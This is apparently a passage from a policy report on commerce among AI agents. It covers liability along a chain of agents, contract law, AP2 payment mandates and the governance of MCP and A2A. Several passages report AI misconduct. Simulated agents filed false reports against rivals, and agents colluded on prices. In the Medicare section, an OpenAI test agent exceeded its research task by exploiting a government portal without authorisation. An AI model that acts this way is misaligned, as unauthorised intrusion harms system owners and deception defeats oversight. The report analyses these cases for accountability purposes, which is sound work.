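The experiment also assumed an honest monitor. If agents report one another instead, some will lie. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated competing marketers, competing chatbots and fishing fleets, with equal numbers of well-behaved and badly behaved agents. At first, any report removed the accused agent. Some of the bad agents had been trained only on unrelated material, such as harmful medical advice, but still filed false reports against rivals. Among the marketers and chatbots, this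 removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score that fell more steeply with each false report. Their best design removed half as many good agents as the original while removing the same share of bad ones. A marketplace that let battery suppliers report each other would need a similar safeguard.

It is less clear whether agents need to know the rules. Garra's agents never learned the penalty formula and showed no clear sign of recognising that a regulator existed, but they still lowered their prices as their profits fell. Cahyono's agents barely responded to an unexplained penalty, and explaining it made a large difference to only one model. Publishing the rules is fairer to firms and makes the monitor easier to check. But it also helps firms stay just below a threshold, a weakness that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

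Finally, a penalty has to affect something that the agent or the firm using it is trying to achieve. The fines affected the simulated firms because they were instructed to maximise profit, which the fines reduced. An agent told to win market share might ignore them. In a real market, the supplier would pay the fines and could then change its agent's instructions. Replacing the agent might not be enough. When Cahyono replaced one member of a colluding pair with a fresh copy of the same model and left the reward unchanged, collusion returned within five episodes in 43 of 60 runs.

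Suspension works only if the supplier cannot return with a new agent under another name, so it depends on credentials that link agents to companies. Fines require someone who can collect them, such as an online marketplace, which could deduct them from what it pays its suppliers. If the clinic buys directly from a supplier, it can deduct a penalty only if their contract allows it.

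## Who is responsible when a chain of agents causes harm?

The express delivery took the clinic's order to €21,500, which was €1,500 over its limit. Asking who is responsible could mean asking whose acts or omissions contributed to the overspend (causal responsibility), who has to find out what happened and tell the others (the duty to explain), or who has to bear the cost (legal liability). These can be different people. After a lorry crash, for example, the haulage company may have to pay, although only the driver can explain what happened.

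### The clinic's €1,500

Lawyers usually begin with causation, asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The carrier's agent added the express service, the supplier's agent accepted it, the clinic's agent did not pass on the €20,000 limit, and nobody at the clinic had decided whether the limit covered delivery. The order might have stayed within the limit if any of these had been different. It would also have done so if the supplier had charged €40 a battery instead of €45, but nobody would blame the supplier for charging the agreed price. There are therefore too many contributors for causation alone to determine who should pay.

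Who has to explain the harm depends on each party's position in the chain and on who has the records. Inside the clinic, the purchasing manager has to explain the overspend to whoever controls the budget. Between the firms, the supplier's explanation matters most, because only its log connects the clinic's order to the carrier's booking. The clinic needs that log even if the supplier did nothing wrong. A contract could require the supplier to hand it over within ten days of a dispute. Without such a term, the clinic may have to sue to see it.

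Liability depends mainly on what the firms agreed. The €20,000 limit is the clinic's own instruction, and the supplier never accepted it, so the firms will argue about the whole €3,500 charge. The €1,500 matters only if the contract includes the limit. The table assumes that the express service is the only delivery charge.

| What the contracts provide | Clinic pays | Supplier absorbs | Carrier absorbs |
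|---|---|---|---|
| €18,000 covers the goods and any delivery | €18,000 | €3,500 | €0 |
| The clinic pays for delivery at cost | €21,500 | €0 | €0 |
| The clinic pays for delivery at cost, up to €20,000 in total | €20,000 | €1,500 | €0 |
| The carrier may charge only for services the supplier ordered, and the supplier's agent ordered none | €18,000 | €0 | €3,500 |

If the clinic has to pay the full €21,500, it might recover €1,500 from the company that supplied its purchasing agent, provided the company had promised that the software would enforce spending limits.

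### When an agent's act counts as its user's act

None of these contracts would work if a firm could avoid them by arguing that its software, not the firm, made the deal. The law ruled out most of that argument before language models existed. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act dates from 1999, and every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Massachusetts law had the same wording in March 2026, according to the state legislature's *Section 14*. The Act's official comment explains that the intention needed to form a contract comes from the way people program and use the machine.

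Under Section 14, the clinic and the supplier can have a binding contract for 400 batteries, but ordinary law determines the contract's terms, including whether it includes express delivery.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed attribution more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. The UN Information Service (2024) announced the commission's adoption of the text in July 2024, and UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) records a resolution on it, adopted without a vote that December. A model law is a template, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Article 7 works like this:

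1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. A person can't escape attribution only because the outcome was unexpected.
4. Other law decides what follows from the attribution, including who is liable.

UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that the second rule attributes an action to the person with the strongest link to it. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The supplier deployed the agent that accepted the express service, controlled that agent's settings, and may have earned a margin on the delivery. The acceptance was therefore the supplier's act, and the order for batteries was the clinic's.

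The Model Law can be applied to a delegation chain by attributing one action at a time, but it has no rule for the chain as a whole. It also does not cover the relationship between a firm and the company that provides its agent. If a fault in the clinic's software caused a bad order, the supplier could still hold the clinic to the order, and the clinic would have to pursue the software company under other law.

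Courts have reasoned in much the same way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It also cites a US court that allowed a claim that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an employer's agent. The Workday case may let someone harmed by a chain of agents bring a claim against a company behind the one they dealt with.

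### Orders that nobody expected

Suppose the clinic's agent orders 40,000 batteries instead of 400. The order is the clinic's act, but it seems harsh to make a small clinic pay €1.8 million. Under Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, the supplier can't rely on the order if the clinic could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the clinic did not expect it. A supplier that had sold the clinic about 400 batteries a year probably couldn't rely on the order.

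Article 8 would help the clinic much less against the express charge, even if the clinic's agent had approved it. The supplier did not know about the €20,000 limit, and €3,500 for urgent delivery might not look odd. A spending limit protects the clinic better if the supplier knows about it. The clinic may have good commercial reasons to keep the limit secret, but it then takes on more of the risk.

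Section 10 of the US Act has a narrower rule for errors. If two firms agree on a check to detect changes or errors in transmission, and one firm skips it, the other can avoid the effect of an error that the check would have caught. The clinic and the supplier could agree that each agent repeats the quantity before an order becomes final. This would help if 400 became 4,000 on the way, but not if the supplier's agent deliberately added a charge, because nothing would have gone wrong in transmission.

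Firms can avoid many of these arguments by writing their own contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute in collaboration with UNCITRAL (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, 2026). The May 2026 version was a working draft that the institute had not yet approved.

### Negligence and defective products

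One option for people who have no contract with an agent's operator is to sue for negligence. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (California Legislature, 2025) summarises the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill. An injured person normally has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the harm.

Blycha and colleagues argue that it is a weak defence to say nobody could have predicted what the agent would do, because the law generally requires only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. Companies have publicly reported many incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, so a company that deploys an agent should know that this can happen.

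A new section of California's Civil Code, as given in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), also bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that somebody else was partly at fault. That last argument is important in a chain of agents. If a customer sued a carrier, the carrier could not blame its agent's autonomy, but it could present evidence that the supplier's agent gave it the wrong instructions.

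Negligence is a poor fit for the clinic's own loss. Courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses through negligence claims, especially between businesses that could have dealt with the risk in a contract. Negligence fits better if an agent's mistake damages equipment or injures somebody.

Under product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart* describes the EU's new directive as a strict-liability regime that now covers software, including AI systems, and some loss or corruption of data. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*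 (2024), and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

The clinic could not use the directive to recover its €1,500. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the directive compensates damage to natural persons, meaning people rather than companies. Suppose, though, that a defect in the clinic's purchasing software made it order the wrong batteries, and a medical device then failed and injured a patient. The patient might have a claim against the software's developer, as well as any against the clinic. If several manufacturers were liable for the same injury, the patient could claim the full amount from any one of them and leave them to divide it.

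The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they record events automatically and people can oversee them effectively. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties help establish what happened, but they don't provide compensation. They cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but probably not an agent that buys batteries. They were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses.

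| Rule | What it settles | How far it deals with a chain |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL Model Law (2024; countries must enact it) | Whose act an automated action was | One action at a time; leaves out software providers |
| US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, section 14 (1999) | Whether agents can form a contract | One contract at a time |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Compensation for people whom defective products harm | Several manufacturers can be liable, but not firms that merely passed on a task |
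| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Who must keep logs and provide oversight | Covers developers and users of one system, not a series of separate agents |
| California's AB 316 (in the code since January 2026) | Removes the defence that the AI acted autonomously | Covers developers, modifiers and users; lets a defendant point to others' fault |

AB 316 comes closest to addressing a chain of agents, because it covers everyone from the developer to the user and leaves the question of shared fault open. But none of these rules was written for a principal whose agent hires another firm's agent, which then hires a third. A court would have to divide the chain into pairs and apply the rules to each pair.

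Blycha and colleagues call the remaining problem a "legal attribution gap" because current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified legal person, with legal terms that software checks as the agent acts. They are right about what the protocols lack but seem to overstate the gap in the law itself, since the Model Law, the US Act and the Air Canada decision all link an agent's actions to a person or company. In the clinic's case, the three firms involved are known, but they disagree about what the contracts require. A registry could help there only if somebody had first written clearer terms.

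### A purchase under AP2

Payment protocols are designed to record more of this in their messages. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses mandates, which are signed statements of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has separate mandates for the purchase and the payment, and each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets conditions for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate approves one exact purchase.

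Suppose the clinic's manager wants the agent to buy batteries while the manager is away.

1. **The agent drafts two open mandates.** The Checkout Mandate describes the batteries. The Payment Mandate sets a budget of €20,000 and names the supplier as the only permitted payee. Eco's *AP2 Protocol Explained* lists budgets, amount ranges and permitted payees among the conditions that an open Payment Mandate can contain.
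2. **The manager signs them.** The manager reads both on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a banking app, which must not rely on a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
3. **The supplier signs a checkout.** This lists the goods and the total price, and it commits the supplier to that version of the order.
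4. **The agent signs two closed mandates.** Each contains a digest of the supplier's checkout, which ties it to that exact order.
5. **The credential provider checks the payment.** This is the company that holds the clinic's payment details, such as a digital wallet. Ordinary software compares the closed Payment Mandate with the manager's conditions. If they match, the provider releases a payment credential for this purchase.
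6. **The supplier checks the purchase.** It compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout that it signed and with the manager's conditions on the goods. Its payment processor then confirms that the credential covers this order.
7. **Both sides get receipts.** The supplier returns a Checkout Receipt, and the payment processor returns a signed Payment Receipt.

If the supplier includes express delivery in the checkout, the total is €21,500 and step 5 fails. The credential provider refuses the payment and returns a receipt with the error, so the clinic keeps its money. The supplier does not have to learn the exact budget, because the agent shows each party only the conditions that party needs to check. Both the limit and the total reach someone who has to compare them, which solves a problem that A2A and MCP leave open.

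An AP2 mandate covers only charges in the checkout. In the clinic's case, the carrier's agent added the express service after the supplier had taken the order. No mandate covers that charge, so the supplier can't collect it through AP2 without a new mandate. But the supplier can still send an invoice for €3,500, and the clinic would again have to argue about the contract.

AP2 does not yet cover chains of buying agents either. The specification mentions that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another but leaves this out of the current version. If the clinic's agent hired a specialist purchasing agent, the two firms would have to work out how to narrow and pass on the manager's authority.

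AP2's limit on reusing open mandates also has a weakness, because it relies on the shopping agent, which the specification elsewhere treats as a potential attacker. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. Otherwise it could buy the batteries twice within the same budget. A cautious credential provider would keep its own record of the mandates it has accepted.

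### Who bears a disputed charge?

AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the manager signed, what the supplier offered and what each party accepted. In a dispute, someone can check the signatures and confirm that the documents refer to the same purchase. These records are evidence of authorisation, but a separate rule for allocating loss determines who pays once the facts are known.

The current AP2 specification leaves dispute resolution out of scope, as well as how long parties must keep their records and how others can obtain them. The earlier version 0.1 included a table meant as a guide to how liability could be allocated, but it lists only scenarios and the evidence for each, not who should pay. For an agent that exceeds its budget, for example, the evidence is the mismatch between the signed mandate and the purchase. According to the text around the table, each payment network will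 set its own liability contracts.

Some disputes would still be easy to resolve. If the manager signed a budget of €25,000 by mistake and the agent spent €21,500, the records would show a valid authorisation, and the clinic would probably have to pay. If the manager signed for €20,000 and a €21,500 payment went through, the records would show that somebody failed to make a required check. Depending on its contracts, the clinic could have a claim against the credential provider, the supplier or the maker of its agent, but the signatures would not establish which claim would succeed.

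Other disputes are about facts outside the messages. If the batteries never arrive, AP2 can show that the clinic paid for them, but the supplier needs a delivery record to show that it sent them. The clinic and the supplier could also disagree in good faith about whether the batteries met a signed mandate for "400 batteries suitable for our monitors".

In *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents, Stone (2026) argues against treating cryptographic proof as proof that a contract has been fulfilled. Cryptographic proof can show that an agent took certain actions, but not that those actions were what its principal wanted. Stone therefore puts cryptographic disputes in a separate class. Blackburn and colleagues make a similar distinction in their payment-approval system. It can record which policy approved a payment, but the organisation that wrote the policy remains responsible for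 it, subject to the law and its contracts.

Better evidence can still change who bears the loss in practice. PayPal expects mandates to give merchants stronger protection in disputes. It processes payments for merchants, so it has an interest in promoting this, but the prediction is plausible because a merchant who can produce the buyer's signature has an advantage over one who can't. But a manager who signs a broad mandate out of habit may find it harder to get the money back, even if the agent bought something useless.

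Another proposal is to set money aside in advance. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) describe an identity system that binds an agent's actions to a human principal, backed by collateral. They say this creates liability that the principal can't deny. The system could stop the clinic from denying that the agent was its own, and a deposit would make a debt easier to collect. But somebody would still have to decide whether the clinic owed the €3,500 before taking it from the deposit.

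### The Medicare breach

The clinic and its supplier could have agreed on terms beforehand, but OpenAI and the Australian government had no such agreement when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government site.

In an internal test, the agent was given the task of researching public spending on medicine. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found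 a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It then read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The portal belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. All dates are in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
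|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
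| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The government makes it public |

OpenAI told the government 83 days after the breach. It said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox.

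How the breach happened is fairly clear. OpenAI's agent carried it out, a flaw in the portal made it possible, and Services Australia's systems failed to detect it. The duty to explain it was much weaker. Reuters reports in The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying anyone of such a breach was at their discretion. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it.

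OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and document the breach, and at least another 29 to report it. A law with a strict reporting deadline would have shortened only the second period, because a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. To shorten the first, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents while they run.

Legal liability remains unsettled. Ministers initially asked a taskforce to consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence. By November, Australia's federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require companies to report such breaches quickly and would create a regulator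 that can impose significant penalties. The review also suggested an offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harm caused by its AI model. Prosecutors would then not have to show that anyone at the company intended the break-in.

Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor, so a civil court may have little damage to compensate. A larger case could test the same questions. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

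### Should operators pay even when they were careful?

Under strict liability, an operator would have to pay for harm its agent caused even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. The Medicare breach shows the appeal of this rule. Services Australia never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agent, had no way to set limits on it, and still had to pay staff to investigate and repair the portal. To prove negligence, the agency would need to know which safeguards OpenAI used and omitted, and most of that evidence is inside OpenAI. Under strict liability, it wouldn't have to prove negligence. Strict liability would also give operators a reason to run fewer risky tests, whereas a negligence rule mainly encourages them to run each test carefully.

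Blycha and colleagues oppose imposing strict liability before companies have the means to manage it. They argue that firms would avoid using agents rather than face large risks they could neither trace nor insure. They have an interest in this argument, since their own registry is meant to supply those means. But the concern about insurance is reasonable, because insurers set premiums from past losses and nobody has good figures on how often agents cause harm. A small carrier might be unable to find affordable cover.

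Supporters could reply that insurance and better records will not appear until someone has to pay for losses. Both sides may be right about different firms, since a large AI developer can absorb early losses while insurers collect data, but a carrier with ten lorries cannot.

Strict liability also requires deciding who the operator is. That is easy in the Medicare case, because OpenAI built, ran and tested the agent. The clinic, however, runs an agent that one company wrote and that uses another company's language model. If the law made only the clinic liable, the two companies best placed to fix a faulty agent would have less reason to do so. If it made all three liable, the companies might charge the clinic more for its software to cover their risk.

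The case for strict liability seems stronger for harm to outsiders than for losses between trading partners, because outsiders have no chance to negotiate. The clinic and the supplier can agree in advance who pays for extra charges, and a general rule could override a bargain that suits them both. Contract law also already allocates some of the risk between such firms. UNCITRAL's guide starts from the principle that a party using an automated system in its business bears the risk of the system's output.

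### Sharing the loss along the chain

Another approach is to divide a loss among everyone who contributed to it. Suppose a court treats the €1,500 as the loss and finds the supplier 50% at fault, the clinic 30% and the carrier 20%. The supplier's share is €750, the clinic's €450 and the carrier's €300.

The result changes if the carrier has gone bankrupt. If each firm owes only its own share, the clinic recovers €750 from the supplier and loses the other €750. If the firms are jointly liable, the clinic can also recover the carrier's €300 from the supplier, so the supplier pays €1,050 and the clinic loses €450. Joint liability protects the injured party, but it can make a solvent firm pay for another firm's mistake. In a long chain, the company with the most money could have to pay for the others, even if its agent played a small part.

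Sharing the loss gives every firm some reason to be careful, including the clinic, which could have passed on its limit. It also avoids placing the whole loss on the firm whose agent acted last, which may have had no way of knowing the limit. But each firm may take fewer precautions because it expects the others to bear part of the loss. Someone also has to work out the percentages from three sets of records that may not match, and for a loss of €1,500, that work would probably cost more than the loss itself.

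For small losses, a fixed rule in the contracts makes more sense. The clinic could require the supplier to get its approval for every extra charge, and the supplier could require the same of its carriers. Any firm that accepted a charge without approval would have to pay it. The supplier would then owe the carrier €3,500 for the express service and could not pass the charge on to the clinic, so it would have a good reason to make its agent ask first next time.

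## Who decides what the protocols say?

A clinic that wants to approve every extra charge has to put that rule into its contract with each supplier. If A2A required agents to ask before adding a charge, every supplier that followed the protocol would have to ask, and the clinic would have less to negotiate. Protocol stewardship, or control over the contents of a specification, therefore affects how exchanges are governed.

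The people who write a specification can make a check compulsory, as A2A does with the authorisation check on every request. They can also only recommend a check, as A2A does with verifying signed Agent Cards, and the clinic then depends on what each supplier's developers chose to build. Or they can provide no standard place for the information a check would need, as A2A does with spending limits.

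Agentic Resource Discovery, a protocol whose authors come from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, launched in summer 2026. Writing about it in *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) points out that whoever controls how agents look for services can also influence which services they find. A battery supplier that fits the search format badly might never hear from the clinic's agent.

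Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers are free to depart from a specification, and that its authors' influence comes from network effects, which make a protocol more valuable to each company as more companies use it. For example, a supplier could add its own spending-limit field, but the field would be useless until its customers' agents filled it in.

### The Agentic AI Foundation

Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and A2A joined in August 2026. The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. The fund had 305 members by 22 October 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

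A member's formal influence depends on its tier. The table lists the fees that the Agentic AI Foundation charges organisations already in the Linux Foundation. Others pay up to $20,000 more.

| Tier | Fee | Governing board | Technical committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum (limit of eight) | $350,000 | One seat each | One seat each |
| Gold | $200,000 | One seat for the whole tier | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | None | None |
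| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The Agentic AI Foundation's platinum members are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All eight joined at its launch, and the charter caps the tier at eight, so a ninth company can't buy a seat unless the foundation raises the cap. More than 40 organisations, including IBM, Salesforce and JPMorgan Chase, have joined as gold members. A Shopify executive represents all the gold members, according to the foundation's *Governing Board*.

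The Agentic AI Foundation's governing board controls the budget, oversees outreach and reviews proposals for new projects. The technical committee sets the requirements for those projects and oversees the foundation's technical direction. The committee's chair works for Anthropic and its co-chair for Microsoft, according to the foundation. MCP's maintainers, not these two bodies, decide which fields an MCP message contains. But Bucknall and colleagues report that the committee's chair is also a lead maintainer of MCP, that its co-chair is a core maintainer, and that another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board.

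The charter also gives some founders a temporary veto. During a three-year "startup period", any platinum member that contributed a project can block amendments to the charter, new rules or policies, a higher platinum cap, and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. Any one of them could, for example, block a second board seat for the gold members even if everyone else on the board agreed. If the period began with the launch, it will end in December 2028. The veto does not cover the text of the specifications.

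### How a proposal gets into MCP

Suppose an engineer at the clinic wants MCP to have a standard field for spending limits.

1. The engineer writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced these proposals, which anyone may make, as part of the project's first formal governance model.
2. The engineer finds a sponsor, such as one of the maintainers, who look after parts of the project like its software kits and documentation.
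3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, discuss the proposal and vote on it.
4. If they approve it, either lead maintainer can still veto it.

The clinic does not have to join the foundation or pay anything for this. But the engineer would have to contribute regularly for two to three months to become a project member and gain the right to submit changes directly to the specification's files.

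The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governance document lists two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other core maintainers. Delimarsky became a lead in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol (2026) also announced that an AWS engineer was joining the core group. Seats belong to individuals, so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the seat. But Bucknall and colleagues find that everyone in MCP's leadership works for one of the eight platinum companies.

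### Replacing a lead maintainer

Lead maintainers serve for life. If one leaves, the other appoints a successor. If both leave, the core maintainers choose a new lead by majority vote within 30 days and run the project by two-thirds votes until then. The core maintainers can also begin a succession if a lead can't give notice and they determine that the lead is unable to continue. That seems to cover serious illness but not a disagreement about the protocol.

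Model Context Protocol's rules on roles are much less clear about how anyone could remove a lead maintainer who wants to stay. The project may revoke a role for breaches of its code of conduct or for long inactivity, "following appropriate review", but the rules don't specify who would review a lead maintainer. They contain no procedure for removing one over a bad technical decision.

Only MCP's two lead maintainers may propose changes to its governance rules, but an amendment also needs the approval of two-thirds of the core maintainers and of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that houses MCP. The leads can therefore block a reform but can't enact one alone, so Bucknall and colleagues slightly overstate the leads' power when they conclude that any decision to make the leadership more accountable rests with these two people. The core maintainers are still a weak check, since the leads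 can appoint and dismiss them.

### The comparison with the Internet Engineering Task Force

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains most of the internet's core protocols, including TCP/IP and HTTP. It has no members, and anyone may join its working groups. These groups decide by rough consensus, and participants often hum to show agreement. Each group's chairs judge when there is enough agreement and whether the group has dealt with objections.

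The IETF fills its senior posts through a nominating committee of ten contributors, drawn at random each year. The committee appoints people to the bodies that approve standards, set long-term technical direction and run the organisation's finances. Contributors can qualify for the draw by, for example, attending three of the last five meetings. A company can improve its odds of having someone on the committee by sending more employees to meetings, but it can't choose who is drawn.

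Contributors can also remove a leader. If 20 eligible people sign a petition, the IETF draws another committee at random, and that committee can remove the leader by a three-quarters majority.

| | IETF | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who may take part in technical work | Anyone | Anyone, with more rights for established contributors |
| Who chooses the leaders | A randomly drawn committee | Existing lead maintainers, or the core maintainers if no lead remains |
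| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | Life for lead maintainers; no term limit for core maintainers |
| Removal of a leader | Petition, then a randomly drawn committee | Leads can remove core maintainers; no clear procedure for leads |

Bucknall and colleagues also present evidence that the IETF is less open in practice than in principle. Participants formally act as individuals, but technology companies pay some of them to take part full-time, which critics call corporate capture. One analysis they cite found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of the IETF's draft documents between 2010 and 2019. Other critics describe confrontational working habits that keep non-profit organisations out. The clinic's engineer would be free to join an IETF working group, but the clinic would have to spare the engineer's time, which is much easier for a large software company.

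The IETF grew out of publicly funded research over decades, so it may be unfair to hold a one-year-old industry foundation to its standard. Bucknall and colleagues do not propose copying it. They also compare the Agentic AI Foundation with two other Linux Foundation funds, which is a closer match:

- The PyTorch Foundation, which supports software for building AI models, gives gold members one board seat for every three members. Under that rule, 43 gold members would have 14 seats.
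- The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports software for running large online services, gives gold members one seat for every five, up to three seats.
- Both funds also give silver members one board seat for every ten, up to three seats.
- The CNCF has a separate advisory board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. A clinic could qualify as one.

Neither fund caps its platinum tier, and Bucknall and colleagues found no equivalent of the startup veto in either. At project level, PyTorch also has a dominant lead maintainer, but a large enough majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. Contributors to Kubernetes, the CNCF's best-known project, elect a seven-member steering committee for two-year terms.

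The Agent Name Service, a newer Linux Foundation project for identifying agents, has also chosen elections. Three of the first five members of its steering committee come from GoDaddy. But the project's charter requires an election within twelve months and then bars any company from holding half the seats or more, according to It's FOSS's *Agent Name Service is Now Part of The Linux Foundation*.

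Reserving seats does not guarantee that people will fill them. AgenticAdvertising.org, which promotes a protocol for agents that buy advertising, offers ten board seats each to marketers, publishers, agencies and technology companies. Marketing Brew's *Agentic advertising trade group debuts board amid broader industry adoption* reports that the technology companies and publishers have filled all of theirs. The board has 22 people so far, so marketers and agencies hold only two of their 20 seats. The group's president had wanted to avoid a standard "built by techies". If a clinic were offered a seat on MCP's steering group, it might not take it either.

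### Speed, coherence and conflicts of interest

The case for MCP's small leadership is that a few people who know the design well can decide quickly and keep the protocol from becoming a collection of unrelated features. Model Context Protocol states that the project deliberately limits the number of core maintainers to keep a "coherent technical vision" as it grows, and that it will delegate more work instead of enlarging the group. The maintainers considered a longer comment period for changes to the governance rules, such as 30 days, but settled on a minimum of five days, which Model Context Protocol defends as long enough to include at least one of the core maintainers' regular meetings.

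The foundation also argues that it is more open than its critics suggest. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who chairs the governing board and works for AWS, presents it as a way to keep a few companies from controlling important AI technology. Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and members of every tier can join the working groups that draft proposals on subjects such as identity and security. Nalley cites MCP Apps, the interactive screens that Anthropic and OpenAI developed together and released in January 2026, as an early success. The two companies agreed on a standard despite being direct competitors, but they built on existing work, so it is hard to tell how much credit the foundation deserves.

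A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the move to the foundation protects A2A from the constraints of a single vendor. Having eight companies with equal board seats is a real improvement on having one company own the protocol. But the companies share some interests, since several of them sell AI models or the computing services that agents run on, while the clinic only buys them.

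Bucknall and colleagues question whether this arrangement is legitimate for MCP, which its own stewards describe as becoming critical infrastructure. People who never contribute to MCP may depend on it, and they have no say in who leads it. Bucknall and colleagues are also concerned about conflicts of interest, since a lead maintainer could steer the protocol towards an employer's products, block a feature that would help a competitor, or reject a security measure that the employer doesn't want. They find no conflict-of-interest policy at the foundation, and its charter lacks the CNCF's explicit commitment to neutrality. They do not allege that anyone has abused this power.

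MCP's rules address part of the problem. Maintainers must put the project ahead of their employers, and the core maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with either side. But neither rule requires maintainers to abstain from voting on features that affect their employers' business. A maintainer could still vote on the clinic's spending-limit field, for example, even if it would compete with a product the maintainer's company sells.

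Critics can copy the open-source text and start a rival protocol. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that this would work now, because MCP is so widely used and many of the companies that might back a rival already support MCP through the foundation. However, they acknowledge that a small leadership might find it easier to impose security improvements. Removing an unsafe feature annoys the developers who rely on it, and a leader facing re-election might delay doing so.

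History partly supports the worry about large committees. In the 1980s, national standards bodies negotiated a rival to TCP/IP called Open Systems Interconnection. They tried to finish the specification before anyone had built working software, and their compromises made it so complex that companies struggled to build compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of the committees were using TCP/IP themselves to coordinate their work by email. But the IETF, whose protocols prevailed, was open to anyone and required working software with each proposal. Its success suggests that a protocol can develop quickly without permanent leaders.

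Speed is a better argument for a small core group than for the other arrangements. PyTorch has a lead maintainer, but colleagues can remove that person. The platinum cap also does little to keep MCP's design coherent, since the governing board doesn't write the specification.

### NIST, the ITU and China

Governments have so far mostly let companies write these protocols. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards, and publishes voluntary guidelines. The National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source software, including agent protocols.

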